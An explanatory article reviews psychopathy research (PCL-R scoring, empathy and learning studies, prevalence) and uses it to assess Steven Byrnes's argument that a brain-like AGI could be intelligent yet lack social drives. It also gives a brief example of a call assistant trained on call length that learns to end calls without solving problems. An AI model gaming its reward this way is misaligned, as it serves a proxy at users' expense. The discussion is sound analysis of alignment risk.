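# Psychopathy as evidence about innate social drives and as an analogy for unaligned AI

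## What is psychopathy, and why do people who study AI refer to it?

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose main features are callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and antisocial conduct. Psychologists have studied it mostly among prisoners. They usually measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), a rating scale developed by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare. People with psychopathy generally do not have delusions or confused thoughts, and many make a good impression on strangers.

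Writers on AI use psychopathy in two ways. Some, including the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, treat it as a natural experiment in which certain people lack something and one can look at what else is different about them. If a person can be intelligent and still care little about anyone's feelings, then kindness may depend on inborn drives that intelligence does not supply. Other writers use the psychopath as an analogy for unaligned AI, a capable system that understands human values without caring about them.

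Psychologists were already using the phrase "natural experiment" in this way. Marsh (2013) explains in *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* that researchers cannot ethically damage a person's emotions to see what follows, so they study people whose emotions an injury or a disorder has already altered. She proposed studying psychopathy to learn about fear. The method works best when the affected people differ from everyone else in only one respect, and whether psychopathy meets that condition depends a good deal on how clinicians diagnose it.

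Both uses rely on three terms from AI and psychology. A *reward function* is the part of a learning system that scores what happens as good or bad, and so shapes what the system learns to pursue. A program that learns a video game by trial and error might get a point for every coin it collects, and after enough games it will steer towards coins. An *innate drive*, in Byrnes's usage, is an inborn brain circuit that supplies reward or punishment, such as hunger or pain. A burn hurts a toddler even if she hasn't yet learned that stoves are hot. An *unaligned AI* is one whose goals differ from what its makers or users intend. If a company wants a telephone assistant to solve callers' problems but trains it to keep calls short, the assistant may learn to get people off the line without solving their problems.

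Psychologists also distinguish two kinds of empathy. *Cognitive empathy* means working out what another person thinks or feels, as when a card player notices that an opponent is nervous. *Affective empathy* means feeling something because of what another person feels, as when a parent winces at a child's fall. A swindler needs cognitive empathy to know what his victim feels, but affective empathy would make it harder for him to cheat the victim. Researchers still disagree about how much people with psychopathy lack either kind.

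### Cleckley's patients

The modern idea of the psychopath owes most to Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist who worked at a veterans' hospital in Augusta, Georgia, in the mid-1930s and published *The Mask of Sanity* in 1941. According to *The Great American Disorder* (Heilskov, 2026), psychiatrists at the time used "psychopathic personality" as a catch-all for habitual criminals, homosexuals, homeless people and others whose conduct society disliked but who did not seem ill. Cleckley wanted to isolate a single syndrome within this category. He described 15 patients at length and drew up 16 criteria.

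The patients had charm and adequate intelligence, and they showed no delusions, anxiety, shame or guilt. They also lied, let people down and committed petty offences for no apparent reason. Their emotions were shallow, they seemed unable to love anybody, and they did not learn from their mistakes. The "mask" of the title is the healthy front that hid these problems.

Cleckley thought the mask hid something stranger than selfishness. One of his criteria is a "specific loss of insight". On Heilskov's reading, he meant that the patients could not grasp the deeper meaning of things like shame, honour, love and hate, rather than that they failed to take another person's point of view or to credit other people with feelings. On this reading, they could lie with a kind of innocence because they had no notion of what guilt is. Cleckley compared the condition to schizophrenia, and in the first edition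 he suggested that it was a form of psychosis, a view he later changed.

Heilskov stresses that these patients could not manage life outside the hospital, followed no life plan, and often acted against their own interests, apparently in full knowledge of it. They do not fit the image of a psychopath as a ruthless man in a good suit. The book has obvious limits as evidence, because Cleckley relied on his own clinical impressions and paid almost no attention to how his patients had grown up. Heilskov wonders whether Cleckley was a genius or a teller of tall tales. Researchers have continued to argue about what he meant. The first systematic ratings of his 15 cases appeared much later, in *Cleckley's psychopaths*.

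### How the PCL-R works

Hare built on Cleckley's portrait to make a scale that different assessors could apply in the same way. A trained assessor interviews the person, following a partly fixed set of questions, and then goes through criminal records and other files, because lying is one of the traits being assessed. The assessor then rates 20 items as 0, 1 or 2. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, these ratings meant no evidence, some evidence and pervasive evidence of a trait. Totals run from 0 to 40. Researchers most often call a person psychopathic at 30 or above, though some use 25 for a milder, "subclinical" form. The average prisoner scores well below 30. The 811 men in *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men* had a mean score of 22.3.

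Eighteen of the items fall into two factors. The interpersonal-emotional factor has eight items. Four concern dealings with other people (superficial charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation) and four concern feeling and conscience (lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness, failure to accept responsibility). The antisocial factor has ten, five on an impulsive, irresponsible lifestyle and five on poor self-control and law-breaking, some of it in childhood. The remaining two items, on promiscuity and short marriages, count towards the total but belong to neither factor. Some descriptions of the scale, such as the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Psychopathy Checklist-Revised*, label the interpersonal-emotional factor "emotional detachment", which is a little misleading because half of its items concern dealings with other people.

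Hare developed the scale among prisoners, and its content reflects that. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) points out that the scale gives crime more weight than Cleckley did, with separate items for juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and criminal versatility. Cleckley held that many criminals are not psychopaths and that some psychopaths never commit a crime.

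### Two people who score 30

Suppose an assessor rates two men, Victor and Dean. Victor lives off a succession of wives. He charms everybody, lies easily, and feels nothing when a marriage ends. He drifts from scheme to scheme, but he keeps his temper and has never been in trouble with the police, even as a boy. Dean has been in and out of custody since he was thirteen. He fights, steals, breaks parole, boasts and cons people, and he has also had several short marriages. But he weeps over a man he once injured, accepts the blame for it, and worries about his daughter.

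| Items | Maximum | Victor | Dean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Emotional | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Lifestyle | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Antisocial | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Promiscuity and short marriages | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Both men reach the usual threshold of 30. Dean does so despite scoring zero on every item about feeling, because the other sixteen items are worth up to 32 points. More than 8.5 million different combinations of item scores add up to exactly 30.

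The example is extreme because Victor and Dean differ as much as the scoring allows, and in real people the traits tend to go together. Graupman, Miller and Kosson (2025), in *Comparing Psychopathy Subgroups Based on Restricted and Unrestricted Offender Samples*, used the PCL-R to rate 1,438 men in a county jail in the American Midwest. The 574 who scored 27 or more averaged 6.4 out of 8 on the emotional items, with a standard deviation of 1.23, so a real Dean would be very rare. Milder versions of the contrast are common, though. When Graupman and colleagues sorted the 574 men by their pattern of scores, they found three groups: 222 mainly manipulative men, 140 "explosive" men with the most charges for violence, and 212 men whose points came more from the items on lifestyle and crime. This last group scored substantially lower than the other two on both the interpersonal and the emotional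 items.

This is a problem for anyone who treats psychopathy as one missing part. A researcher who compares high scorers with low scorers is averaging over Victors and milder Deans, so a real lack of feeling in the Victors may look smaller than it is, and a difference in impulsiveness may have nothing to do with feeling. Researchers could analyse the emotional items separately, but assessors agree least on those items. Graupman and colleagues had two raters score some of the men independently and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.91 for total scores across the whole jail sample, but 0.45 for the emotional items among the high scorers, which they class as weak or poor. Some of that drop is expected, because high scorers resemble one another and small disagreements between raters then have a larger effect on the agreement figure.

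Half of the 20 items describe irresponsible or antisocial behaviour. Researchers who select people by total score have therefore already selected for bad conduct, so they cannot present it as a discovery about what happens when feeling is absent. The cutoff score of 30 is also a convention. Marsh notes that psychopathic traits seem to vary continuously across the population, so it is usually safer to call a capacity "low" in psychopathy than "missing".

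### Neighbouring labels

*Antisocial personality disorder* is the official diagnosis in the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, which does not list psychopathy as a separate disorder. Clinicians diagnose it largely from conduct, namely law-breaking, deceit, aggression and irresponsibility. Lack of remorse is one criterion, but a person can qualify without it. Dean would qualify easily, but Victor would not, because the manual requires conduct problems before the age of 15. Most prisoners with the diagnosis score below 30 on the PCL-R. Heilskov remarks that the DSM describes, roughly, a common scoundrel, while Cleckley's psychopath is much odder. The manual's fifth edition does let clinicians add "with psychopathic features" under an alternative model of personality disorder.

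*Callous-unemotional traits* are low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion in children. Researchers study them as a possible precursor of psychopathy. Marsh describes early signs as moderately reliable predictors of the adult disorder, so a child with these traits will not necessarily develop it. One advantage of these traits over PCL-R totals for the natural-experiment argument is that they exclude criminal history and relate more directly to the feelings in question.

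*Sociopath* has no settled meaning. The American psychologist George Partridge popularised "sociopathy" around 1930 as a term for a persistent failure to follow social norms. Scientific American's *What "Psychopath" Means* treats it as another name for psychopathy, and AI writers use "sociopath" informally in roughly that sense. Some researchers reserve "sociopathy" for offenders who score high on the lifestyle and crime items and comparatively low on the interpersonal and emotional ones. That definition fits Dean and is close to the reverse of what AI writers mean, since they are thinking of someone like Victor. Graupman and colleagues call their own group of this kind "antisocial-lifestyle psychopathy" instead of sociopathy.

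### How common it is

The best-known estimate comes from Sanz-García and colleagues, who pooled 15 studies covering 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics and put the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5 per cent. Individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 per cent, and the results depended a lot on the instrument. The pooled figure was 1.2 per cent (confidence interval 0 to 3.7) in studies that used the PCL-R or one of its versions, and 5.4 per cent in studies that used other instruments, mostly self-report questionnaires.

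In two of the student samples, a person qualified as psychopathic by scoring 3 or more on at least half of a questionnaire's 16 statements. Marsh quotes one of them: "My main purpose in life is getting as many goodies as I can." Other researchers set the threshold two standard deviations above the average of a reference group. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2 per cent of that group will pass it however kind or callous its members are, so the definition partly determines the measured prevalence.

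Pooled prevalence also varied with the type of sample, from 1.9 per cent in community samples to 8.1 per cent among university students and 12.9 per cent among employees of certain organisations. The last figure comes from only three studies and 668 people. Once Sanz-García and colleagues allowed for the type of sample, the effect of the instrument fell just short of statistical significance. Prevalence was 7.9 per cent among men and 2.9 per cent among women. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) later applied six definitions of psychopathy to one sample of 682 people, using a general personality questionnaire, and found consistently low rates.

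Psychopathy is much more common in prisons than in the general population. In the North American samples that Hare used to standardise the PCL-R, 15.7 per cent of male prisoners scored 30 or more, and a separate meta-analysis found a rate of 27.8 per cent among people who had committed homicide. At these rates, a psychologist who wants 50 people with psychopathy would have to assess about 4,200 members of the public, most of whom have no criminal file to check, or about 320 male prisoners. Most choose the prisoners, which makes it hard to separate their subjects' lack of feeling from whatever else put them in prison.

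## Do people with psychopathy fail to understand others, or fail to care?

Researchers have found some support for the idea that a man like Victor understands people well and just doesn't mind hurting them. More surprisingly, they have also found that many people with psychopathy can take another person's point of view, or respond to another person's pain, when an experimenter asks them to, but do so less when nobody asks.

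### How harming comes to feel bad

The British psychologist James Blair proposed a well-known explanation of callousness in 1995. Animal behaviour researchers had noticed that a dog winning a fight usually stops attacking when the loser shows submission. Blair suggested that humans have a similar brake, which he called the violence inhibition mechanism. Metapsychology's *The Psychopath*, a review of a later book by Blair, describes the mechanism as innate and common to many mammals.

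Suppose a three-year-old boy pushes his sister off a swing and she cries. On Blair's theory, her crying sets off an inborn reaction that makes him stop and feel bad, without his having to work out what tears mean. After a few such episodes he links pushing with the bad feeling, so the mere thought of pushing her makes him uneasy and he holds back. Once he is old enough to imagine what she feels, the idea of her being unhappy can set off the reaction without any tears. Blair thought this was how children come to see hurting people as wrong in itself, rather than merely against the rules. A boy without the mechanism can still learn that pushing gets him sent to his room, but his sister's tears give him no reason to stop.

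Blair later widened the theory in *Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy* (2005), which compared four explanations, including his own, and proposed an "integrated emotion systems" model. The model centres on the amygdala, a brain structure that helps people learn which things lead to good or bad outcomes. In the model, as *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* describes it, a frightened or sad face normally works as a punishment and a happy face as a reward. Someone whose amygdala responds weakly does not learn to connect his harmful acts with the sadness they cause, so aggression remains an ordinary way of getting what he wants.

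The 1995 theory proposed a mechanism specifically for inhibiting violence, triggered by other people's distress. The later theory proposes that people with psychopathy have a general weakness in learning from good and bad outcomes, such as other people's distress. If the later theory is right, they should also do badly at learning tasks in which nobody can be hurt.

### Learning from gains and losses

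*Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy* (Blair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2004) tested this with 19 psychopathic men and 21 comparison men. Eight numbers appeared on a screen ten times each, and each time the men could press a key or do nothing. Pressing for four of the numbers won 2,000, 1,400, 700 or 1 point, and pressing for the other four lost the same amounts. The men had to learn by trial and error which numbers to avoid.

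The psychopathic men pressed for the losing numbers more often than the comparison men did. The comparison men were better at avoiding the numbers with the largest losses than those with small losses, but the size of the loss made no such difference to the psychopathic men. Both groups responded to the size of the gains. This looked like a problem with learning from punishment but not from reward.

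A second experiment complicated that conclusion. *Impaired decision-making on the basis of both reward and punishment information* (Blair, Morton and colleagues, 2006) tested 21 psychopathic men and 19 comparison men, selected from a pool of 250 in English prisons. The two groups did not differ significantly in age or on two tests of intelligence. Each man repeatedly chose between two pictured objects, such as a duck and a raccoon, each worth a fixed number of points between −1,600 and 1,600. Choosing the lower-valued object counted as an error.

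| Choice between | Errors, psychopathic men | Errors, comparison men |
|---|---|---|
| Two losses | 22.4% | 8.9% |
| Two gains | 13.3% | 8.4% |
| A gain and a loss | 8.8% | 4.0% |

The psychopathic men did worse on every type of choice, including choices between gains, but they had the most trouble with losses. Errors on the loss trials rose with scores on the interpersonal-emotional factor of the PCL-R (r = 0.44), and adding the antisocial factor did not improve the prediction. This supports Blair's account because it links the learning problem to callousness and charm more than to a criminal record.

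Judging by the standard errors, the true gap on the loss trials could be anywhere from about 6 to 21 percentage points. The comparison men averaged only 7.8 on the PCL-R, while the average prisoner in other samples scores in the low twenties. Blair and colleagues were therefore comparing two extremes, which makes a difference easier to detect but tends to exaggerate how much psychopathy matters across prisoners in general.

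### Understanding on request

In the studies reviewed in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (Chang, Tillem and colleagues, 2021), adults with psychopathy and children with callous-unemotional traits had no trouble working out what someone else believed or intended. Results for recognising emotions were mixed. In one study, adults with psychopathy could tell from a cartoon that a character loved an object, but had difficulty with the two-layered judgement that one character loved the same object as another. In another, callous teenagers were worse than others at judging what the guests felt in a 15-minute film of a dinner party. Chang and colleagues suspect that complicated material is the problem. They also point out that the guests in the film are white and middle-class, so some viewers may do badly because the setting is unfamiliar.

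People with psychopathy generally understand what others feel, but fear may be an exception. Marsh cites meta-analyses in which they were worse at recognising fear in faces, bodies and voices, and less consistently worse at recognising sadness. She retells a story from one of Hare's books about a bank robber who had noticed that tellers shook, and that one had been sick. He supposed that teller was "pretty messed up inside" but could not say why. When Hare asked how he would feel with a gun pointed at him, he listed things he would do. He could see the signs of fear and predict what frightened people do, but he seems not to have understood the feeling, perhaps because he had felt little fear himself.

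The most striking evidence is about whether people take another person's perspective without being asked to. *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (Drayton et al., 2018) tested 106 male offenders in a high-security prison. Each man saw a picture of a room with dots on the walls and a human avatar facing one way, and had to judge how many dots either he or the avatar could see. Suppose there are two dots, one of them behind the avatar. An ordinary person who is asked how many dots he can see himself is slower to answer "two" than he would be if the avatar could see both. He seems to register the avatar's view even though it is irrelevant to the question.

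Men with higher PCL-R scores showed less of this slowing. They did as well as the others when the question was about the avatar's view. The men who slowed least also tended to have more assault charges, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths' Disregard for Others is Not Automatic* (2018).

Psychologists disagree about whether the dot task measures anything to do with minds. As *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* recounts, one team found the same slowing, though weaker, when an arrow or a two-coloured block replaced the person. The experiments in *Beyond avatars and arrows* produced the slowing with an unfamiliar figure that had no features of a living agent. But white participants in one study took a white avatar's perspective more often than a black avatar's, which is hard to explain if the avatar is only a pointer. If it works mainly as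 a pointer, the prisoners with high scores were just less easily distracted by an irrelevant cue. The task also involved judging only what someone could see, not what they felt.

Meffert and colleagues (2013) studied feeling by scanning the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 comparison subjects. The experiment had three parts (University of Groningen, 2013). Participants first watched films of one hand touching another in a loving, dismissive, painful or neutral way. They then watched the films again after being told to empathise with the people in them. Finally, a researcher touched the participants' own hands in similar ways so that the team could find the brain regions each person used for such experiences.

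During the first viewing, the psychopathic men showed less activity than the comparison group in regions involved in movement, emotion and touch. The difference was much smaller when participants were told to empathise. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* reports a similar pattern among offenders looking at unpleasant pictures. Those with high psychopathy scores responded less when they just looked at the pictures, but like everyone else showed more activity when asked to increase their emotional response.

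The men in these studies seem to have a capacity that they often leave unused. This does not mean that they care on request, because a brain scan can show that someone is vividly imagining pain, but not whether he minds that another person is in it. Evidence about behaviour is scarcer. In *Empathy and altruistic behavior in antisocial violent offenders with psychopathic traits*, Mayer and colleagues (2018) had violent offenders and a comparison group watch videos and then decide how much to share in a game where the other player had no say. The offenders shared less throughout, but videos designed to arouse empathy substantially increased sharing in both groups. However, not all violent offenders have psychopathy, and within the study high psychopathy scores went with lower self-reported empathy.

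### Right and wrong

Blair's 1995 theory predicts that psychopaths will treat moral wrongs as mere breaches of convention, because it holds that people learn the difference from other people's distress. Hitting a waiter is a moral wrong because it hurts someone, whereas wearing pyjamas to a restaurant only breaks a convention. Researchers test whether people make this distinction by asking them if an act would be all right if the rules allowed it. Blair notes that healthy children make the distinction from the age of 39 months.

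The psychopathic offenders Blair tested did fail to separate the two kinds of act, but in the opposite direction. They tended to say that both kinds were wrong, even if the rules allowed them. Blair thought they wanted to seem reformed. That is plausible for men whose release depends on it, but if so, the test could not show what they really thought.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) redesigned the test of whether people can tell moral wrongs from conventional ones. They gave 109 offenders a forced choice, so the men could not do well by condemning every act. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the men distinguished the two kinds of wrong, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

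Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) pooled the research on psychopathy and moral judgement. They found statistically significant but small correlations, roughly 0.1 to 0.2. At that strength, the more psychopathic of two randomly chosen people would give the more unusual moral answers about 53 to 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Averages may also hide opposite associations between different psychopathic traits and moral judgement. *Rational, emotional, or both?* used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Interpersonal and antisocial traits were associated with accepting the sacrifice and emotional traits with refusing it, but only when participants also saw emotional feedback.

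Sorting acts correctly is a fairly limited kind of moral knowledge. Cleckley's patients could also talk about guilt, but on Heilskov's reading they had no notion of what it was. Levy (2014) argues in *Psychopaths and blame* that even psychopaths who know what morality requires do not deserve full blame, because their actions lack the right kind of content. Still, the experiments give little support to the idea that psychopaths do harm because they never learned the rules.

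### A fault in feeling or in attention?

The psychologist Joseph Newman explained much of this evidence differently. On his "response modulation" account, people with psychopathy can feel and learn from punishment, but once they are pursuing a goal, they fail to shift attention to anything outside it. On this view, a thief intent on a wallet does not notice the owner's expression. As Rothemund and colleagues (2012) explain, Blair traces the problem to weak basic emotional activation, whereas Newman holds that a weak emotional response may itself result from poor control of attention.

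Newman and David Kosson reported an early test in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*. Sixty white male prisoners played a game for money. In one version, they could win money by responding to some signals and lose it by responding to others, and the psychopathic men made more losing responses than the other prisoners. In the other version, their only goal was to avoid losses, and the psychopathic men did as well as the others. If they had been unable to learn from punishment, they should have done worse in both versions.

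The 2006 experiment with the duck and the raccoon is evidence against Newman's attention account. Its psychopathic participants did worst when both objects meant a loss and there was no possible gain to distract them. Newman's supporters could reply that those trials were mixed with others in which the men were winning points, and that the overall goal was still to win. This is a fair reply, but it makes the account harder to test, because almost any task contains some goal that could have held the participant's attention.

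Arielle Baskin-Sommers, a psychologist at Yale, has developed the attention account and worked on the dot experiment. In another of her team's studies, which Dolan (2017) describes in *Yale scientist*, participants made gambling choices and then learned what they would have won had they chosen differently. People high in psychopathy reported at least as much regret as others, but they did not use the prospect of regret to make better choices the next time.

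The results on instructed empathy fit this account well, since an instruction to empathise makes the other person's feelings the goal. But they don't rule out Blair's explanation, because a weak inborn reaction would also produce a weak unprompted response, and someone told to empathise might make up for it by deliberate effort. One study that Chang and colleagues reviewed supports this possibility. Adults with psychopathy judged emotions correctly but showed more activity than others in several brain regions that people use to judge emotions.

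The attention account has more trouble explaining why the condition makes people callous. Many people become absorbed in what they are doing, yet are mortified when they learn that they have hurt someone. The account also does not easily explain the difficulty with frightened faces in tasks where the face is the only thing to look at. Indifference could also cause the inattention, since people attend to what interests them. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* leaves open whether psychopathic people focus less on emotional material or are less motivated to respond to it. A person who ignores others' feelings because they do not matter to him is failing to care, even if his behavior is recorded as inattention in a laboratory task.

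### The sceptical case

Some critics doubt that there is a well-established deficit to explain. Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths (2020) reviewed the evidence for three common claims about people who score high on the PCL-R: that they are especially dangerous, do not respond to treatment, and have no conscience. They concluded that the research did not support these claims. The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen went further in *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), arguing that decades of experiments have failed to find the abnormalities the diagnosis assumes, and that psychiatrists and courts should stop using it.

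The critics have a strong case on brain imaging. In 2022 Deming, Heilicher and Koenigs reviewed 81 MRI studies of adults and 53 of young people, and most had found no relationship between psychopathy and the amygdala's structure or activity. Studies with less statistical power were more likely to report reduced activity, as one would expect if many of those reports were flukes. Most of the locations that researchers had reported as amygdala were not mainly inside it. That same year, *The amygdala–insula–medial prefrontal cortex–lateral prefrontal cortex pathway and its disorders* still described amygdala dysfunction as an accepted defining feature of psychopathy.

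Some results go in the opposite direction. In *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition*, offenders with higher psychopathy scores showed a stronger amygdala response to a signal of something unpleasant, but the signal inhibited their behaviour less. Findings in men also do not always apply to women, according to *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy*.

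When other critics attacked the use of the PCL-R in American death-penalty cases, a group of forensic researchers accused them of reviewing the literature selectively. That dispute was largely about predicting violence in prison, so it does little to settle whether high scorers lack feeling. A better defense of the research is that total scores mix men like Victor with men like Dean, so a study that uses total scores may miss a deficit confined to the emotional traits. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role*, a scoping review from 2025, describes the evidence of poor cognitive empathy as mixed, but reports that weak affective empathy generally goes with psychopathy, particularly with the interpersonal-emotional factor. Two meta-analyses from 2022, by Burghart and Mier and by Campos and colleagues, also found reduced affective empathy.

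### How large and how reliable is the deficit in caring?

Much of the pooled evidence on empathy comes from questionnaires, so it is partly circular. An assessor who gives a man two points for callousness has already judged that he cares little about others, so the man's own report of low concern adds only slightly to the evidence. Independent evidence has to come from people's behavior or bodily responses in situations that the rating did not cover.

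That evidence mostly points towards reduced concern, but its strength varies a lot. Difficulty in recognising fear has meta-analytic support. More than one laboratory has found weaker unprompted responses to other people's pain, though Meffert's study included only 18 psychopathic men. Poor learning from losses is clear in comparisons of extreme groups, but the losses were only points on a screen. Differences in moral judgement are close to negligible, and the amygdala findings are too inconsistent to support any theory of what has gone wrong. None of these studies shows that people with psychopathy are wholly unmoved by others' suffering. On average, they probably respond to it less than other people do, but researchers have not measured the difference well, and it shrinks when someone directs their attention to the suffering.

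## Does psychopathy show that kindness depends on innate drives?

Psychopathy is good evidence that intelligence alone does not make a person kind, but weaker evidence about what does. Genes clearly matter, though they might act on fear or on the pleasure of company rather than on an inborn circuit for kindness. Cruelty is also hard to explain with the circuit that Byrnes proposes.

### Byrnes's argument

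Byrnes sets out the argument in *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, revised in 2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could learn to do almost anything a person can, and a "brain-like" AGI would learn and plan using the same kinds of algorithm as the human brain. He divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain, starts out knowing nothing and learns over a lifetime. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn circuits that reward or punish the learning part. On this view, a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek respect largely because their inborn circuits reward different things.

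The argument then runs as follows:

1. Some people, whom Byrnes calls high-functioning sociopaths, are generally intelligent. They understand science, language and themselves, and can carry out elaborate plans.
2. Other people's happiness and good opinion move them very little. They can answer questions about what is honourable or just, but the answers do not motivate them.
3. So general intelligence does not require the usual social drives.
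4. So a brain-like AGI could be intelligent and lack those drives.
5. It would lack them unless its programmers built them in.

Byrnes supports the third step with other cases, such as autistic people and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and hardly any negative social emotions. He also has a general reason to doubt that intelligence could supply the missing motive. If someone tells you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears, you will ask why, and no answer will persuade you to do it unless it ultimately appeals to something you already want or dislike. Byrnes thinks moral arguments ultimately appeal to inborn social drives.

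Psychopathy is evidence about the first four steps, which concern what is possible. The fifth is a prediction about what engineers will do. Byrnes expects them to copy the learning part of the brain, add the few drives that intelligence needs, such as curiosity, and then reward whatever they want done, such as raising a bank balance. Nobody knows how the brain produces compassion, and developers could build a working AGI without finding out. His prediction may well be right, but the existence of callous people does not make it more likely. Similarly, colour-blind people show that a person can get by without full colour vision, but not that engineers will fit robots with black-and-white cameras. Byrnes also limits the prediction to brain-like AGI. When a reader pointed out that today's language models are mostly helpful, he replied that they differ too much from brains to be evidence for or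 against his prediction.

Even the third step is slightly too strong. Byrnes grants that the people he has in mind have some social instincts, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. He doubts that their circuits are wired differently from anyone else's, and thinks their social drives are just very weak. He also suspects that an AGI would need an innate attraction to human speech and activity to learn from people. The cases therefore show at most that intelligence can develop alongside very weak concern for others, not that it can develop without any social drives.

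### Are there intelligent people who care very little?

Byrnes bases the first two steps on having known "a couple" of such people very well. The small number matters less than it would in a survey, because one genuine case proves that something is possible. But he inferred what they felt from their behavior, and he could have been wrong.

Research on IQ strengthens the argument. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* reviews earlier studies and finds little support for Cleckley's belief that his psychopaths were usually cleverer than average. The main meta-analysis, *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019), found a tiny correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and total psychopathy scores. If both traits follow bell curves, people two standard deviations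 above average in psychopathy have a mean IQ of about 98, and about 13 in 100 of them score above 115, compared with 16 in 100 of the general population.

Total psychopathy scores could hide a problem for Byrnes. His argument depends on there being people who are both clever and unfeeling, and a high scorer might be only one of these. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that the emotional traits went with slightly lower intelligence and the interpersonal traits with slightly higher intelligence. *Clarifying the Relationship between Psychopathy and Intelligence* (2020) reports a similar split among 253 people outside institutions: manipulativeness went with a larger vocabulary, while scores on the emotional responsiveness scale were negatively related to scores on a verbal reasoning test. None of these associations is strong enough to rule out clever, callous people. However, IQ tests do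 not measure how well people manage their lives, and many people with psychopathy are impulsive and plan badly.

### How low arousal might weaken kindness

Byrnes's explanation of callousness starts from his theory of ordinary caring, published as *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Suppose Maya sees her friend Tom wince. Inborn detectors for faces and voices register that she is attending to a person. For a fraction of a second, her brain stops tracking her own bodily feelings and uses what it has learned from her own pains to guess that Tom feels bad. A brain circuit then turns this guess into a punishment for her because she regards Tom as a friend, whereas it would be rewarding if she regarded him as an enemy.

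The size of the reward or punishment depends on Maya's physiological arousal, or how alert and activated her body is. Byrnes thinks a brief jump in arousal signals that an encounter matters. This would explain why a person may like her boss and her neighbour equally but react much more strongly to the boss's mood.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the circuit's effects into four kinds. Sympathy Reward makes us feel good or bad because a friend or someone we admire does. Approval Reward makes us feel good or bad because such a person feels good or bad about us. The other two apply to enemies. Schadenfreude Reward makes their suffering pleasant, and Provocation Reward makes picking fights with them pleasant. Byrnes thinks one circuit can produce both sympathy and a desire for approval because it responds most strongly when someone looks at us or speaks to us, and at those moments the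 other person is usually thinking about us. So Maya comes to want Tom to be pleased with her, as well as pleased in general. Imagining his reaction can be enough, so she may feel ashamed of something he will never discover.

Byrnes suggests that sociopathy stems from low arousal. If arousal multiplies social rewards but doesn't affect hunger and most other drives, a person with low arousal will want food, comfort and excitement as much as anyone, but sympathy and approval will motivate them only weakly. He uses this to explain the psychologist Martha Stout's observation that sociopaths often play for pity. Most people find it embarrassing to be pitied, but someone with weak Approval Reward can seek pity simply because it works.

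This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how large a multiplier's effect could be. A man finds a wallet he could steal, and the money is worth +3 to him. At full arousal, the thought of the owner's distress is worth −3 and the thought of the owner's contempt is worth −2, for a total of −5.

| | Full arousal | One-tenth arousal, social rewards shrink | One-tenth arousal, all rewards shrink |
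|---|---|---|---|
| Money | +3 | +3 | +0.3 |
| Sympathy Reward | −3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Approval Reward | −2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | −2 | +2.5 | −0.2 |

At full arousal the total is −2 and he leaves the wallet alone. At one tenth of that arousal, the bad feeling shrinks from −5 to −0.5, so the total becomes +2.5 and he takes it. Any multiplier below 0.6 makes the total positive, even though his knowledge of wallets and their owners hasn't changed.

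The last column shows why Byrnes needs the multiplier to be selective to explain callousness. In the 2024 essay, he also considers a version he finds more elegant, in which arousal makes all good things seem better and all bad things worse. Low arousal would then shrink the money's appeal too, and the man would still have a faint reason to leave the wallet. Blair's experiment with the duck and the raccoon fits the selective version poorly, because the psychopathic men did worse even though no other person had anything at stake. Byrnes calls this part of his theory speculative and oversimplified at best, and he does not know where in the brain the relevant neurons are.

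### Do people with psychopathy have low arousal?

Researchers usually measure arousal by heart rate or by skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. The skin conductance evidence supports Byrnes more than the heart rate evidence does. *Born this way?*, a review of the biology of psychopathy, describes a meta-analysis in which Lorber pooled 95 studies. People with psychopathy had lower skin conductance at rest and during tasks, and it rose less in response to events. Lorber found no comparable link between psychopathy and heart rate. Portnoy and Farrington pooled 114 studies and found that antisocial people had lower resting heart rates, but the results varied significantly with the kind of antisocial behaviour measured. A low heart rate may therefore have more to do with offending than with lack of feeling.

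*No Association Between Autonomic Functioning and Psychopathy and Aggression* provides further evidence for this from 112 young adults with multiple problems. Researchers took four resting measures, including heart rate and skin conductance. Psychopathy and aggression scores together did not significantly predict any of them, and the data favoured the hypothesis of no relationship by factors of about 10 to 22. Callous-unemotional scores in particular had almost no connection with heart rate or skin conductance.

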